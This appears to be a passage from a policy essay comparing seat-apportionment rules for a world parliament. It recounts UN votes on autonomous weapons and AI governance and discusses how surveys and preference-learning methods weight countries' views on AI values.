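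Population figures are also uncertain. According to IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century*, the UN's 2024 estimates cover 237 countries and areas and draw on 1,910 censuses, but some countries' latest censuses are old. Nigeria last held one in 2006 and the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 1984. In Nigeria, where population affects each region's share of federal money and political representation, politicians have accused one another of inflating the count since the 1960s, and the government annulled the 1962 census.

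In an 800-seat house, overstating its population by 10 percent would gain China about 14 seats, Nigeria two and Germany at most one. Most small countries would gain nothing, but Kuwait, which is just short of its first seat, could get it by adding only a little over 100,000 people to its count. The square-root rule makes cheating less rewarding, since a 10 percent exaggeration adds only 5 percent to a country's weight. A better protection is to use the UN's estimates instead of governments' own figures, because UN demographers can check a census against births, deaths and earlier counts.

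### Seats in 2050 and 2100

The UN Population Division expects the world's population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. The table uses country projections from the Division's 2024 edition to divide 800 seats by population. Each country's share is shown before rounding.

| | 2025 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 142.3 | 139.1 | 118.3 |
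| China | 137.6 | 104.3 | 49.7 |
| United States | 33.8 | 31.5 | 33.1 |
| Nigeria | 23.1 | 29.7 | 37.5 |
| Germany | 8.2 | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| Tuvalu | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| All of Africa | 151 | 204 | 300 |

By 2100, China would lose almost two thirds of its seats, and Nigeria would have more seats than the United States. By 2050, India and China together could no longer block a two-thirds decision, because they would have only about 243 of the 267 votes needed to block it. The African countries could block one by 2100 if they all voted the same way.

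Population change would shift seats and votes less under other rules. Under Bummel's formula, which gives each country two base seats, Africa would go from roughly 185 seats to 265 by 2100, and China from 75 to about 28. Under the square-root rule, China would still have 65 percent of India's weight in 2100, with only 42 percent of India's population. If each state had one vote, population change would have no effect.

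Population projections for 2100 are unreliable. The UN's figure is 700 million lower than the one it published a decade earlier, a difference equal to about 55 seats. A charter should therefore set out a procedure for redistributing seats instead of a table of future seats.

If the UN's population projection for 2050 is right, the number of seats China is entitled to will fall by a little over one a year. Redistributing seats every ten years would leave China with about 13 too many by the end of each period, and redistributing every five years would halve that excess. Redistribution should also be automatic, or it could stall as the IMF's quota reforms did. The US Congress could not agree on a new distribution after the 1920 census, so the states kept their old seats for another decade. India froze the division of parliamentary seats among its states in the 1970s so that those that had slowed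 their population growth would not lose representation. China could ask for a similar freeze. If it kept its 2025 seats until 2100, each person in China would then have nearly three times as much representation as under a proportional division.

### Delegates from countries without free elections

People often object that a world parliament would seat many delegates who were not freely elected. Bummel tried to measure this in a study summarised in the UNPA Campaign's *A democratic world parliament is possible, study concludes* (2009). He compared four ways of dividing 675 to 809 seats, each giving every UN member at least two. Two relied mainly on population, and the other two also counted contributions to the UN budget. Using Freedom House's ratings, he found that 56.9 to 67.1 percent of delegates would come from electoral democracies.

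These results are out of date. Freedom House counted 121 electoral democracies in 2003, according to *United Nations Parliamentary Assembly*. Democracy Without Borders' *Global freedom declined for two consecutive decades* (2026) puts the number at 106 of 195 countries in Freedom House's latest report, unchanged from a year earlier. To qualify, a country needs at least 7 points out of 12 for its electoral process, 20 out of 40 for political rights overall and 30 out of 60 for civil liberties. Freedom House added the civil liberties minimum in 2018, so part of the fall reflects a stricter definition.

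The V-Dem Institute, a research centre in Gothenburg, gives a lower estimate of how many people live in democracies. In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) use its data to class 87 countries, with 26 percent of the world's people, as democracies and 92 as autocracies. The largest disagreement is over India, which V-Dem classes as an electoral autocracy, meaning that it holds multiparty elections but falls short on requirements such as free expression and fair competition.

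The table shows the share of votes or seats that democracies would get under each classification, both with India counted as a democracy and with it not. The Freedom House rows use its country list from the previous edition. V-Dem does not rate 21 very small UN members, so the V-Dem rows use Freedom House's classification for them, which counts all except Brunei as electoral democracies.

| | One vote per state | Bummel's 800 seats | Seats by population |
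|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom House, India a democracy | 54% | 48% | 43% |
| Freedom House, India reclassified | 53% | 38% | 25% |
| V-Dem, India an autocracy | 54% | 40% | 26% |
| V-Dem, India reclassified | 55% | 49% | 44% |

The two classifications give almost the same results if India is classed the same way in both. Under either one, and however India is classed, democracies no longer have a majority with Bummel's formula. The Campaign for a UN Parliamentary Assembly still says that most delegates would come from democratic states. That is now true with one vote per state, but not with the formula closest to the campaign's own plans.

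These estimates can change quickly because one country can hold many seats. Indonesia would have 17 under Bummel's formula. It scored 28 for civil liberties in Freedom House's previous edition, two points below the minimum, and counting it as a democracy would bring the share in the first row to about half. V-Dem considers 21 countries and territories too close to the line between democracy and autocracy to class with confidence. Depending on how they are classed, democracies would have between 34 and 44 percent of the seats under Bummel's formula, even with India still classed as an autocracy.

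Freedom House gives India 31 points for civil liberties, one more than the minimum. If India lost two points, all 77 of its seats would move to the other side of that threshold. Freedom House's report describes India's 2024 general election as generally free and fair, but also reports harassment of journalists and opposition claims that officials had wrongly removed large numbers of people from the voter rolls. The Wire (2025) quotes V-Dem as saying that India became an electoral autocracy in 2017. Open's *Assembly Elections 2026* (2026), an Indian opinion piece, rejects V-Dem's label as one-sided.

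Whether a country is classed as a democracy or an autocracy matters less than whether delegates from rival parties would fill its seats. If India's lower house divided the country's 77 delegates in proportion to its parties, the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party would get about 34, the Indian National Congress 14 and other parties and independents the rest, whereas China's parliament has no opposition members it could send. Classing both countries as autocracies hides this difference, so the share of delegates from democracies is only a rough guide to how many would act independently.

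The delegates most likely to follow government orders would come from the 59 countries that Freedom House rates "Not Free". These countries have 40 percent of the world's people and would get about 285 of Bummel's 800 seats, enough to block a decision that needs a two-thirds majority if they all voted together. Their governments do not agree on everything, but some already cooperate at the UN. Freedom House names Belarus, China, Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Venezuela and Zimbabwe among a group of governments that has worked to keep human rights defenders out of official hearings. Those seven countries would have about 104 seats.

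### Scaling votes by a democracy rating

One response is to give undemocratic governments less weight. Monbiot suggested in 2003 that each government's vote in the General Assembly should depend on its country's population and on its score in an index of democracy. This was separate from his plan for a directly elected world parliament. A simple version of the formula is:

weight = population × democracy score

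Freedom House's latest scores are 62 out of 100 for India, 9 for China and 81 for the United States. With these scores, India would have about seven times China's weight instead of roughly the same weight, and the United States would have more than twice China's weight instead of a quarter of it.

Monbiot hoped that governments would become more democratic to gain influence. The incentive is probably weak where it matters most, because a ruler who might lose power in a free election has little reason to risk one for extra votes in New York. It could be stronger for a government like India's. India's score fell by one point in 2025, which under this formula would have reduced its weight by as much as losing 23 million people.

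One objection to the formula is that people would lose influence because they have bad rulers. People in China already have no free vote at home, and their country would also lose most of its voting weight abroad. This objection is weaker when governments cast the votes, as in Monbiot's General Assembly. A government that does not answer to its people has no claim to voting weight based on their number, so discounting its vote takes little away from them. Barberà and Jackson's welfare formula treats a dictator's vote in much the same way. In a world parliament, however, the discount would also reduce the number of seats available to any independent or opposition delegates from the country, so the case for democracy ratings is much weaker there than in the General Assembly.

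A second difficulty is that the raters would become powerful. Freedom House relied on 134 analysts and 28 advisers for its latest edition, and V-Dem draws on more than 4,200 experts. Both use careful procedures, but governments would have far more reason to pressure these people if their scores determined voting power. Few governments outside the West would accept a rating by a Washington-based organisation such as Freedom House, and governments could bargain over an official UN rating.

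A stricter alternative is to admit only elected legislators. *United Nations Parliamentary Assembly* describes a suggestion by the network Parliamentarians for Global Action to do this through a non-governmental organisation, which would not need the consent of undemocratic states. Dieter Heinrich, an early advocate of a UN assembly, objected that nobody could be sure whom it represented. On the 2026 figures, its members would come from countries with at most 43 percent of the world's people, or about a quarter if India did not qualify. That might be acceptable for a campaigning body, but hardly for one that claims to represent the world.

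### Voting by country or by party

The seat formulas matter less if delegates from the same country regularly disagree, and the European Parliament shows that they can. In *Democratic Politics in the European Parliament* (2007), Simon Hix, Abdul Noury and Gérard Roland studied more than 12,000 recorded votes from 1979 to 2004. They measured how united each group was with an index that compares the most popular of three options (yes, no and abstain) with the other two:

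cohesion = (members choosing the most popular option − ½ × all other members) / total members

The index is 1 if everyone makes the same choice and 0 if members divide equally among all three choices. The two largest political groups scored roughly 0.9, meaning about 93 of every 100 members in each group voted the same way. Members from the same country were much less united. The groups also became more cohesive over time, even though they took in parties from more countries. The left-right divide explained more of the voting than nationality did.

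This is strong evidence that an international parliament can divide along party lines. However, the Parliament recorded only some of its votes in those years, often at a political group's request, so members may have kept to party lines less closely in the other votes.

The European findings are much weaker evidence about delegates from authoritarian countries. In an earlier study, Hix found that when their national party and European group disagreed, members of the European Parliament usually sided with the national party, which controls whether they can stand again. Germany's members vote against each other because several rival German parties choose them. Delegates from a one-party state would have the same career incentive, but it would make them vote as a bloc because one party controls all their careers. The European findings therefore suggest that India's delegates would split and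 China's would not.

Evidence from other international parliaments supports this caution. In *Citizen-centred or state-centred?*, Winzen and Rocabert examined all 38 that existed within international organisations between 1945 and 2019. They looked at whether members were directly elected, whether seats followed population and whether members formed ideological groups across borders. Only the European Parliament and the parliament of Mercosur, a South American trade bloc, were strongly citizen-centred by these measures. Direct elections and cross-border groups existed almost only in a few regional organisations of democracies. The study covers the parliaments' rules, not how their members voted, but it suggests that a world parliament would start without the conditions that made party voting possible in Europe.

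### Protecting delegates from their governments

The campaign proposes several safeguards for delegates from autocratic countries. Delegates could vote by secret ballot and sit by political group, and the assembly's statutes could forbid governments to track how individual delegates vote or to recall delegates before their terms end.

Secret ballots are the most promising of these, because a government cannot easily punish delegates if it does not know how they voted. The secrecy has to be compulsory, since otherwise a government could order its delegates to vote openly, and delegates must have no way to prove their choice, such as by photographing their ballots. Even then, the totals can reveal disobedience. If a motion to condemn China passed with only ten votes against, Beijing would know that most of its 75 delegates had disobeyed. Secrecy also does not help when a ruling party has chosen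 delegates for their loyalty.

Secrecy has a serious drawback, because it hides votes from everyone else too. Voters in Germany or India could not tell whether their delegates had kept their promises, and political groups could not see which members had voted against the group. This would make it harder to build the party discipline that works against national blocs in Europe. Secret ballots make most sense for electing officers and for motions about a particular government, where the danger to delegates is greatest. Votes on general laws should normally be public.

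A ban on tracking votes cannot be enforced when votes are public, since anyone can read the record. A ban on recall is easier to enforce and worth having, but a government could still drop a delegate at the next selection, prosecute her or threaten her family. A single long term without reappointment would remove the first threat, and the right to live in the host country with her family would reduce the others. Seating delegates by political group is easy and may help them form ties across borders, but it does not protect them.

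How delegates get their seats matters more than any of these rules. *World Parliamentary Assembly* quotes a 1947 open letter in which Albert Einstein argued that UN delegates have no real freedom because governments appoint them, and that they could follow their consciences if they answered to voters. Where free elections are impossible, the campaign would have national parliaments rather than governments choose the delegates, including some from opposition factions. This would help in countries with a weak but real opposition, but it would change little in China, where the ruling party also controls the parliament.

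The campaign also suggests considering rules that would let the assembly judge its members' independence. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe already reviews the credentials of national delegations, but on political balance it checks only whether a delegation fairly reflects the groups in its national parliament. A delegation from a one-party parliament could therefore pass. A world parliament would need a stricter test, such as whether opposition parties could compete for seats in the national parliament. It should probably leave the decision to an independent court, because a majority that can expel members for lack of independence could also use that power against its opponents.

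## How each scheme would shift influence over AI values

The table shows the share of seats or votes each rule would give the main sides in a dispute over AI values. The fifth column adds together the shares of the two AI-producing countries.

| Rule | India | China | United States | United States and China | 129 smallest states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per state | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 67% |
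| Seats by population | 17.8% | 17.2% | 4.2% | 21.4% | 9% |
| Seats by population, at least one per state | 16.3% | 15.6% | 3.9% | 19.5% | 17% |
| Bummel's two base seats | 9.6% | 9.4% | 2.5% | 11.9% | 36% |
| Taagepera and Hosli's curve | 2.0% | 1.9% | 1.3% | 3.3% | 46% |
| Square-root rule | 4.6% | 4.5% | 2.3% | 6.8% | 31% |
| 0.9 rule | 14.5% | 14.1% | 4.0% | 18.1% | 12% |
| Schwartzberg's formula | 6.5% | 12.6% | 8.9% | 21.5% | about 30% |
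| Schwartzberg's formula with computing capacity | 6.1% | 9.3% | 25.6% | 34.9% | 25% or more |

One vote per state gives the smallest states almost eight times their share of the world's people, taking most of the difference from India and China. Seats by population give India and China their largest shares and the small states their smallest. Guaranteeing every state a seat doubles the small states' share and reduces India's seats by just under a tenth. Bummel's base seats cut India's and China's shares by almost half, and Taagepera and Hosli's curve cuts them by almost nine tenths. The square-root rule raises the shares of small states and middle-sized ones such as Germany, while the 0.9 rule changes little except for the smallest states. Schwartzberg's formula doubles the American share and cuts India's by nearly two thirds. Counting computing capacity instead of budget contributions gives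 the United States six times its share of population, but gives China only about half of its population share.

Plans with two chambers do not have a single row in the table, because a law has to pass both chambers and a country's share can differ between them. In Bummel's plan, for example, India has 9.6 percent of one house and 0.5 percent of the other.

The AI-producing countries have almost the same combined share under Schwartzberg's formula as under population, but China's part of that share is less than three fifths under Schwartzberg's formula and four fifths under population. China would gain most from a population rule and the United States from a capacity rule, so the two are unlikely to defend the same formula, even if both want to keep outsiders from regulating their companies.

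### Recounting the UN's votes on autonomous weapons

Votes in the UN General Assembly show how much these differences might matter. Since 2023, the Assembly has voted every year on a resolution about lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. The shares below show how much support each resolution would have had under four sets of weights.

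| | India | China | United States | One vote per state | Population | Square root | Schwartzberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Against | Abstained | For | 97% | 74% | 92% | 90% |
| 2024 | Abstained | Abstained | For | 98% | 96% | 97% | 97% |
| 2025 | For | Abstained | Against | 96% | 91% | 94% | 86% |

The 2023 row uses the vote in the Assembly's disarmament committee, where the United Nations recorded 164 states in favour, five against and eight abstaining. Human Rights Watch (2024) lists the three states that opposed the 2024 resolution and the 15 that abstained. For 2025, the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records 164 states in favour, six against and seven abstaining.

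The calculation leaves out abstentions, as the Assembly does, and counts every state as a supporter unless it was named as opposing or abstaining. Between nine and 16 states did not vote each year, so real support was probably a little lower, but not by enough to reverse a simple majority. Even if the 16 absent states in 2023 had been the most populous of those counted as supporters, the remaining supporters would still have had 57 percent by population.

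All four rules therefore pass all three resolutions, but the margins differ a lot. In 2023, weighting votes by population would have raised the opposition from 3 percent to 26 percent, partly because India voted against. If China had voted against too, support would have fallen to 61 percent, below the two thirds needed for recommendations on peace and security. With one vote per state, the same change by China would have made little difference.

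How abstentions are counted can matter as much as the weights. The 15 states that abstained in 2024 included India and China and had 40 percent of the world's people. If abstentions counted as votes against, as in the EU's Council, the resolution would have had the support of 86 percent of states, but those states had at most 58 percent of the population. It would have failed a two-thirds test by population but passed easily under the other three sets of weights.

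A second resolution in 2025, on military uses of AI more generally, passed by 167 votes to five, with five abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi opposed it. Support would have been 93 percent with votes weighted by population, 95 percent under the square-root rule and 88 percent under Schwartzberg's formula, which gives the United States far more weight than the other rules do.

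In 2026, 163 states supported the latest resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Support has hardly changed in four years, even though India and the United States have swapped sides.

### The vote on the UN's scientific panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it (United Nations, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*). The panel summarises research on AI's opportunities and risks. It does not set rules, but what it treats as a risk may influence what governments regulate.

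In February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote on the 40 people the Secretary-General had recommended for the UN's artificial intelligence panel. It called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The General Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to two, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Paraguay also voted against them, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

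Newsday reported that China and Russia voted for the appointments, along with American allies in Europe. The UN's summary lists only the four states that did not support them, so it does not show how India voted. Parvathaneni (2026), in *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel*, later welcomed the panel's work on India's behalf and endorsed the statement of the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries.

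An exact recount is impossible because seventy-two states did not vote, but the supporters' minimum share can be calculated by assuming they were China, Russia and the 115 smallest states that could have joined them. They would have had 85 percent of the two sides' combined population, 92 percent of the square-root weight and at least 79 percent of Schwartzberg's weight. The appointments would therefore have passed under every rule, whatever India did.

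The panel follows none of these rules. Its members include two people each from the United States, China and Germany and one each from India, Nigeria and Saint Kitts and Nevis, according to UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel*. In proportion to population, India would have about seven of the 40 places and Germany less than half of one. Members serve in a personal capacity, so the imbalance matters less than it would in a parliament, but the spread of nationalities clearly helped make the list acceptable, and Mexico's representative praised its geographic balance.

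### Results that a contributions test would reverse

A test based on money could have changed two other results. In December 2025 the Assembly voted 118 to nine, with 44 abstentions, to demand that people keep control over the command systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. The nine opponents were the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, Argentina, North Korea, Burundi and the Central African Republic. Together they have 9 percent of the population of UN members but pay about 33 percent of the regular budget.

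Under the strict version of the Binding Triad, supporters would also need two thirds of the contributions of those voting. If every member voted, the nine opponents would hold just under a third of contributions, not quite enough for a veto. But 66 members abstained or stayed away, so their contributions would not count. The opponents' share would rise above a third if those 66 together pay as little as about 1 percent of the budget, and they very probably pay more. The resolution would therefore most likely have failed despite winning 93 percent of the votes cast.

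The closest AI vote was in November 2026, on a Russian draft resolution about the UN's role in governing civilian AI. A General Assembly committee approved it by 79 votes to 57. There were 47 abstentions according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), or 42 according to Век's *Российская резолюция об искусственном интеллекте одобрена во Втором комитете Генассамблеи ООН* (2026). The United States, the European Union, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Switzerland, Norway and Paraguay opposed it.

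If all 27 EU members voted against, these opponents account for 36 of the 57. They have about 13 percent of the population of UN members but pay roughly 60 percent of the budget, so the draft would have failed a contributions test even if it needed only a simple majority. Under Schwartzberg's single weighted vote, all 57 opponents would have had at least 35 percent of the vote, and the supporters would probably have needed China's 12.6 percent to beat them. EconoTimes does not report how China or India voted, so the result under that formula is uncertain.

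These two cases suggest that the choice of rule matters most when rich countries disagree with most others, as on the Russian draft. Whether money counts toward a country's votes can then decide the result. When almost every government agrees, as on autonomous weapons, the weights change only the margin. The dispute over who should write the rules for civilian AI is much more like the Russian draft than the autonomous-weapons resolutions.

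### What government votes can and cannot predict

A recount of government votes is still a poor forecast of how elected delegates would vote. India opposed the resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, abstained in 2024 and supported it in 2025. Opinion among its 1.46 billion people is unlikely to have changed twice in two years. In *India's Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING)* (Permanent Mission of India, 2025), the Indian delegation thanked the sponsors for accommodating its concerns but still preferred to handle the subject under an existing weapons treaty. The United States changed sides after a new president took office.

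Bloc voting exaggerates these changes. If India's share of the vote in 2023 had been split evenly between supporters and opponents, as it might have been among delegates from rival parties, support by population would have been 86 percent instead of 74. An American delegation of Democrats and Republicans would also have been unlikely to vote as a bloc in 2025.

Governments often vote for reasons that have little to do with AI. Ukraine supported the scientific panel but abstained because it objected to the Russian nominee, who it said had close links with Russian state institutions. On the Russian draft, Canada described its objections as mainly procedural, and Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to attend the next global dialogue. Unpaid contributions can also affect the count, because a member that owes two full years of them loses its vote. On the day of the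 panel vote, the Assembly noted that Ghana, Togo and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had paid enough to bring their debts below that limit.

None of these votes covered how an AI system should talk about religion, when it should refuse a request or how far it should respect parents' authority. Public surveys are a better guide to those questions, though an incomplete one.

### Whether weights would change the content of the values

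The division of seats would matter for fairness even if people everywhere wanted the same things from AI, but it would affect the resulting values only if they wanted different things. Ipsos (2026) surveyed 32 countries for *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* and found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI than people in Europe and North America, who were more nervous.

Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean have about 67 percent of the world's people and 80 of the UN's 193 member states. Europe and Northern America have 14 percent of the people and 45 of the states. If delegates shared their regions' mood about AI, excited delegates from the first group would outnumber nervous ones from the second by almost five to one if seats followed population, but by less than two to one if every state had an equal vote. Under Schwartzberg's formula, Europe and Northern America would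 have around 31 percent of the votes, almost enough to block a two-thirds decision by themselves.

This is only weak evidence about values. Someone can be excited about AI and still want strict limits on it. Online surveys in poorer countries tend to miss people with little education or no internet connection. Regional averages also don't show how much people within each region disagree.

In *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) asked visitors to a website whom a self-driving car should spare if it could not avoid killing someone. They collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. People almost everywhere preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. But the preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries than in a group of mostly Latin American ones.

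On such questions, different weights would more often change how strong a rule is than what it favors. The participants chose to visit the website and were not representative of their countries, so the exact differences are not very reliable. The broad pattern is more convincing because it held across so many countries.

Religion divides countries more sharply. *The Global God Divide* (Tamir, Connaughton and Salazar, 2020) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 34 countries that asked whether people must believe in God to be moral and have good values. In the four reference countries surveyed, 93 percent of Nigerians, 79 percent of Indians, 44 percent of Americans and 37 percent of Germans thought so. An assembly might face a similar disagreement if it had to decide whether AI tutors should teach that morality depends on religion.

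The next table shows how a small assembly of these four countries would vote under each rule. In the middle column, each country's delegates split in the same proportions as its people. In the last column, each country casts all its votes for its majority's view.

| Weights | Belief is necessary, divided delegations | Belief is necessary, bloc votes |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per country | 63% | 50% |
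| Square root of population | 69% | 66% |
| Population | 73% | 80% |
| Schwartzberg's formula | 58% | 41% |

With divided delegations, the religious view wins a simple majority under every rule. If a two-thirds majority is required, it passes under population and square-root weights but not under equal votes or Schwartzberg's formula. With bloc votes, the result depends on the rule even at a simple majority. India and Nigeria win easily under population weights and tie with the United States and Germany under equal votes. Under Schwartzberg's formula, the two rich countries win, even though almost three quarters of the people hold the opposite view.

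The example has only four countries and leaves out China, so it is far too small to predict how a real parliament would vote. In it, weights matter most when opinion divides rich countries from poor ones, when delegations vote as blocs, or when the threshold is high, and this probably holds more widely.

There is also a reason not to settle this question by any majority, which is that a German atheist and a Nigerian Christian can both use an AI tutor that explains what each believes, without either having to outvote the other. World rules seem most useful for AI behaviour that affects people other than the user, such as help with weapons or fraud. Countries may well agree more on these subjects, although a survey would be needed to establish that.

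### How consultations on AI behaviour weight countries

AI companies and research groups already ask people in many countries how models should behave. Their sampling plans work much like a seat formula, because a country's influence equals its share of the participants unless the organisers weight the answers.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) asked more than 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank possible answers to difficult questions. The company compared the rankings with its model spec, decided for itself which differences to act on, and changed some passages. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research organisation, runs recurring surveys called Global Dialogues, each with roughly 1,000 participants from more than 60 countries.

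Organisers can divide a survey sample of 1,000 people among countries by either of the two basic rules. If they recruit in proportion to population, they need about 178 people from India, 172 from China, 42 from the United States, 29 from Nigeria and ten from Germany, and would include a Tuvaluan about once in every 870 surveys. If they recruit equally from 19 countries, each supplies about 53 people. Compared with the proportional sample, India's influence falls by more than two thirds and Germany's rises fivefold.

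A proportional sample gives each person equal weight but gives almost no reliable information about small and middle-sized countries. With ten Germans in the sample, the margin of error on a yes-or-no question is about 31 percentage points either way. Taking the same number of people from every country gives much better information about each one, but it distorts the total if the organisers add the answers together without weighting them by population.

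Surveys can correct for differences in population more easily than parliaments can. Organisers can recruit a few hundred people in every country covered, then weight each country's answers by its population to get a world average. They can also publish an average that counts every country equally, which would show whether the result depends on the weighting. A company can't reasonably dismiss the result as the product of an unfair sample if the two averages agree. If they disagree, it has to explain which one it used.

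Weighting cannot correct every bias in a survey. The sample misses people who are offline or do not speak the survey's language, so giving Nigerian answers more weight increases the influence of only the well-connected Nigerians who responded. People in authoritarian countries may also hesitate to answer political questions honestly. And a survey of 19 or 60 countries leaves out most UN members, however the organisers weight the answers.

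### Weights inside the training of models

Developers face the same choice when they train a model on people's comparisons between answers. They usually fit a single score to each answer and train the model to produce answers with high scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, when the people comparing answers have different preferences, these scores rank answers by Borda count. This voting rule scores an answer by how often it wins comparisons, averaged over all its rivals.

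Suppose three countries, Alda, Bero and Cima, have 60, 30 and 10 percent of the world's people. A student asks a chatbot whether to accept the career her parents have chosen. The chatbot could advise her to obey, set out both sides or advise her to decide for herself. Everyone in Alda likes "obey" best, then "both sides", then "decide for yourself". People in Bero like "both sides" best, then "decide for yourself", then "obey". People in Cima like "decide for yourself" best, then "both sides", then "obey".

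"Obey" beats each of the other answers by 60 percent to 40, but "both sides" beats "decide for yourself" by 90 to 10. "Both sides" therefore has the highest Borda count, since its shares against its two rivals add up to 130, compared with 120 for "obey" and 50 for "decide for yourself". The usual method would favour this compromise even though 60 percent of the people like it less than obedience, while a majority vote would favour obedience and give the other 40 percent nothing.

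Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Population-Proportional Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, try to give each group influence in proportion to its size, even if the developer does not know who belongs to which group. Their method relies on a simple limit. No more people can have an answer as their first choice than prefer it to its strongest rival. In the example, this limit is 60 percent for "obey", 40 percent for "both sides" and 10 percent for "decide for yourself". Dividing each by their total of 110 gives the probability with which the model should produce each answer:

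- obey: 60/110, or 55 percent
- both sides: 40/110, or 36 percent
- decide for yourself: 10/110, or 9 percent

These are close to the true group sizes of 60, 30 and 10 percent. Permanent minorities do better under this method than under ordinary majority rule, because Cima's preferred answer appears some of the time instead of never.

Proportional answers are reasonable when several replies are acceptable, such as in advice about careers or food, but they make little sense for limits on dangerous behaviour. If 10 percent of people wanted a model to help users build weapons, helping in one conversation out of ten would not be a compromise, because anyone could get the help by asking repeatedly. An assembly would need to decide which subjects need proportional answers and which need one rule for everybody.

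The method also leaves open how much each country should count. It weights each country by the number of comparisons its raters supplied. If Alda, Bero and Cima supplied equal numbers, "both sides" would beat each rival answer by two to one, and the model would produce it half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. A developer who hires most of its raters in one or two countries has already given those countries more weight, probably without meaning to.

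### What happens when a vote fails

An AI system has to behave in some way, so if a vote on its values fails, the developer's choice remains in force. This gives developers, and indirectly the countries that regulate them, an advantage that vote counts don't show.

Talks on autonomous weapons show how strong this advantage can be. States party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November 2026. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres, in a video message, urged delegates from more than 120 states to move towards negotiating a binding agreement. The states agreed to develop regulations by 2028, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Arab News, 2026). But opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia weakened the text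 and left open whether any future rules would be binding, according to CNA's article of the same title (2026).

More than 160 states have backed resolutions on the subject every year since 2023. They would have had a large majority under any of the weightings used in the recount, but the talks work by consensus, so the number of supporters did not matter. Meanwhile, armies and weapons makers can still decide for themselves how much control to leave to people.

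A world parliament with a two-thirds threshold would be much harder to block. Under population weights, the United States would have 4.2 percent of the votes and would need allies with another 29 percent to stop a rule for AI companies. Under the version of Schwartzberg's formula that counts computing capacity, it would need allies with only about 8 percent. This is another reason to be wary of capacity weights, since they would make blocking a rule easiest for the country with the most to gain from blocking it.

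Combined majorities would add to the developers' advantage. Small states could use the extra vetoes too, but vetoes would help them much less, because blocking a decision would not replace an American or Chinese company's values with their own.

Changing what happens after a failed vote could therefore help them more than a few additional seats. An assembly could require its approval before companies release a model with certain abilities. Any minority large enough to block a vote could then keep the model off the market. In Bummel's house, for example, the 129 smallest states could prevent a two-thirds approval. This might be acceptable for a few very dangerous abilities, but it would be excessive for ordinary products, because people could lose a model they needed over an unrelated political quarrel.

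For values that every model must have in some form, it would be better for delegates to vote on complete alternatives. If they disagreed about when a model should refuse questions about a government's opponents, for example, they could choose between two full rules by simple majority, with a run-off if there were more than two. One rule would always win unless there was a tie. The company's own policy could be one of the alternatives, but it would not win automatically whenever the others failed.

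This would remove deadlock in the assembly, but companies and governments could still refuse to comply. If an American company ignored the chosen rule with its government's support, the company's values would still reach users around the world. Other countries could then refuse to buy its models or exclude them from their markets. The strength of that pressure would depend on the size of those markets and whether people there have a good alternative, so India could exert far more of it than Tuvalu even if the two had equal votes in the parliament.
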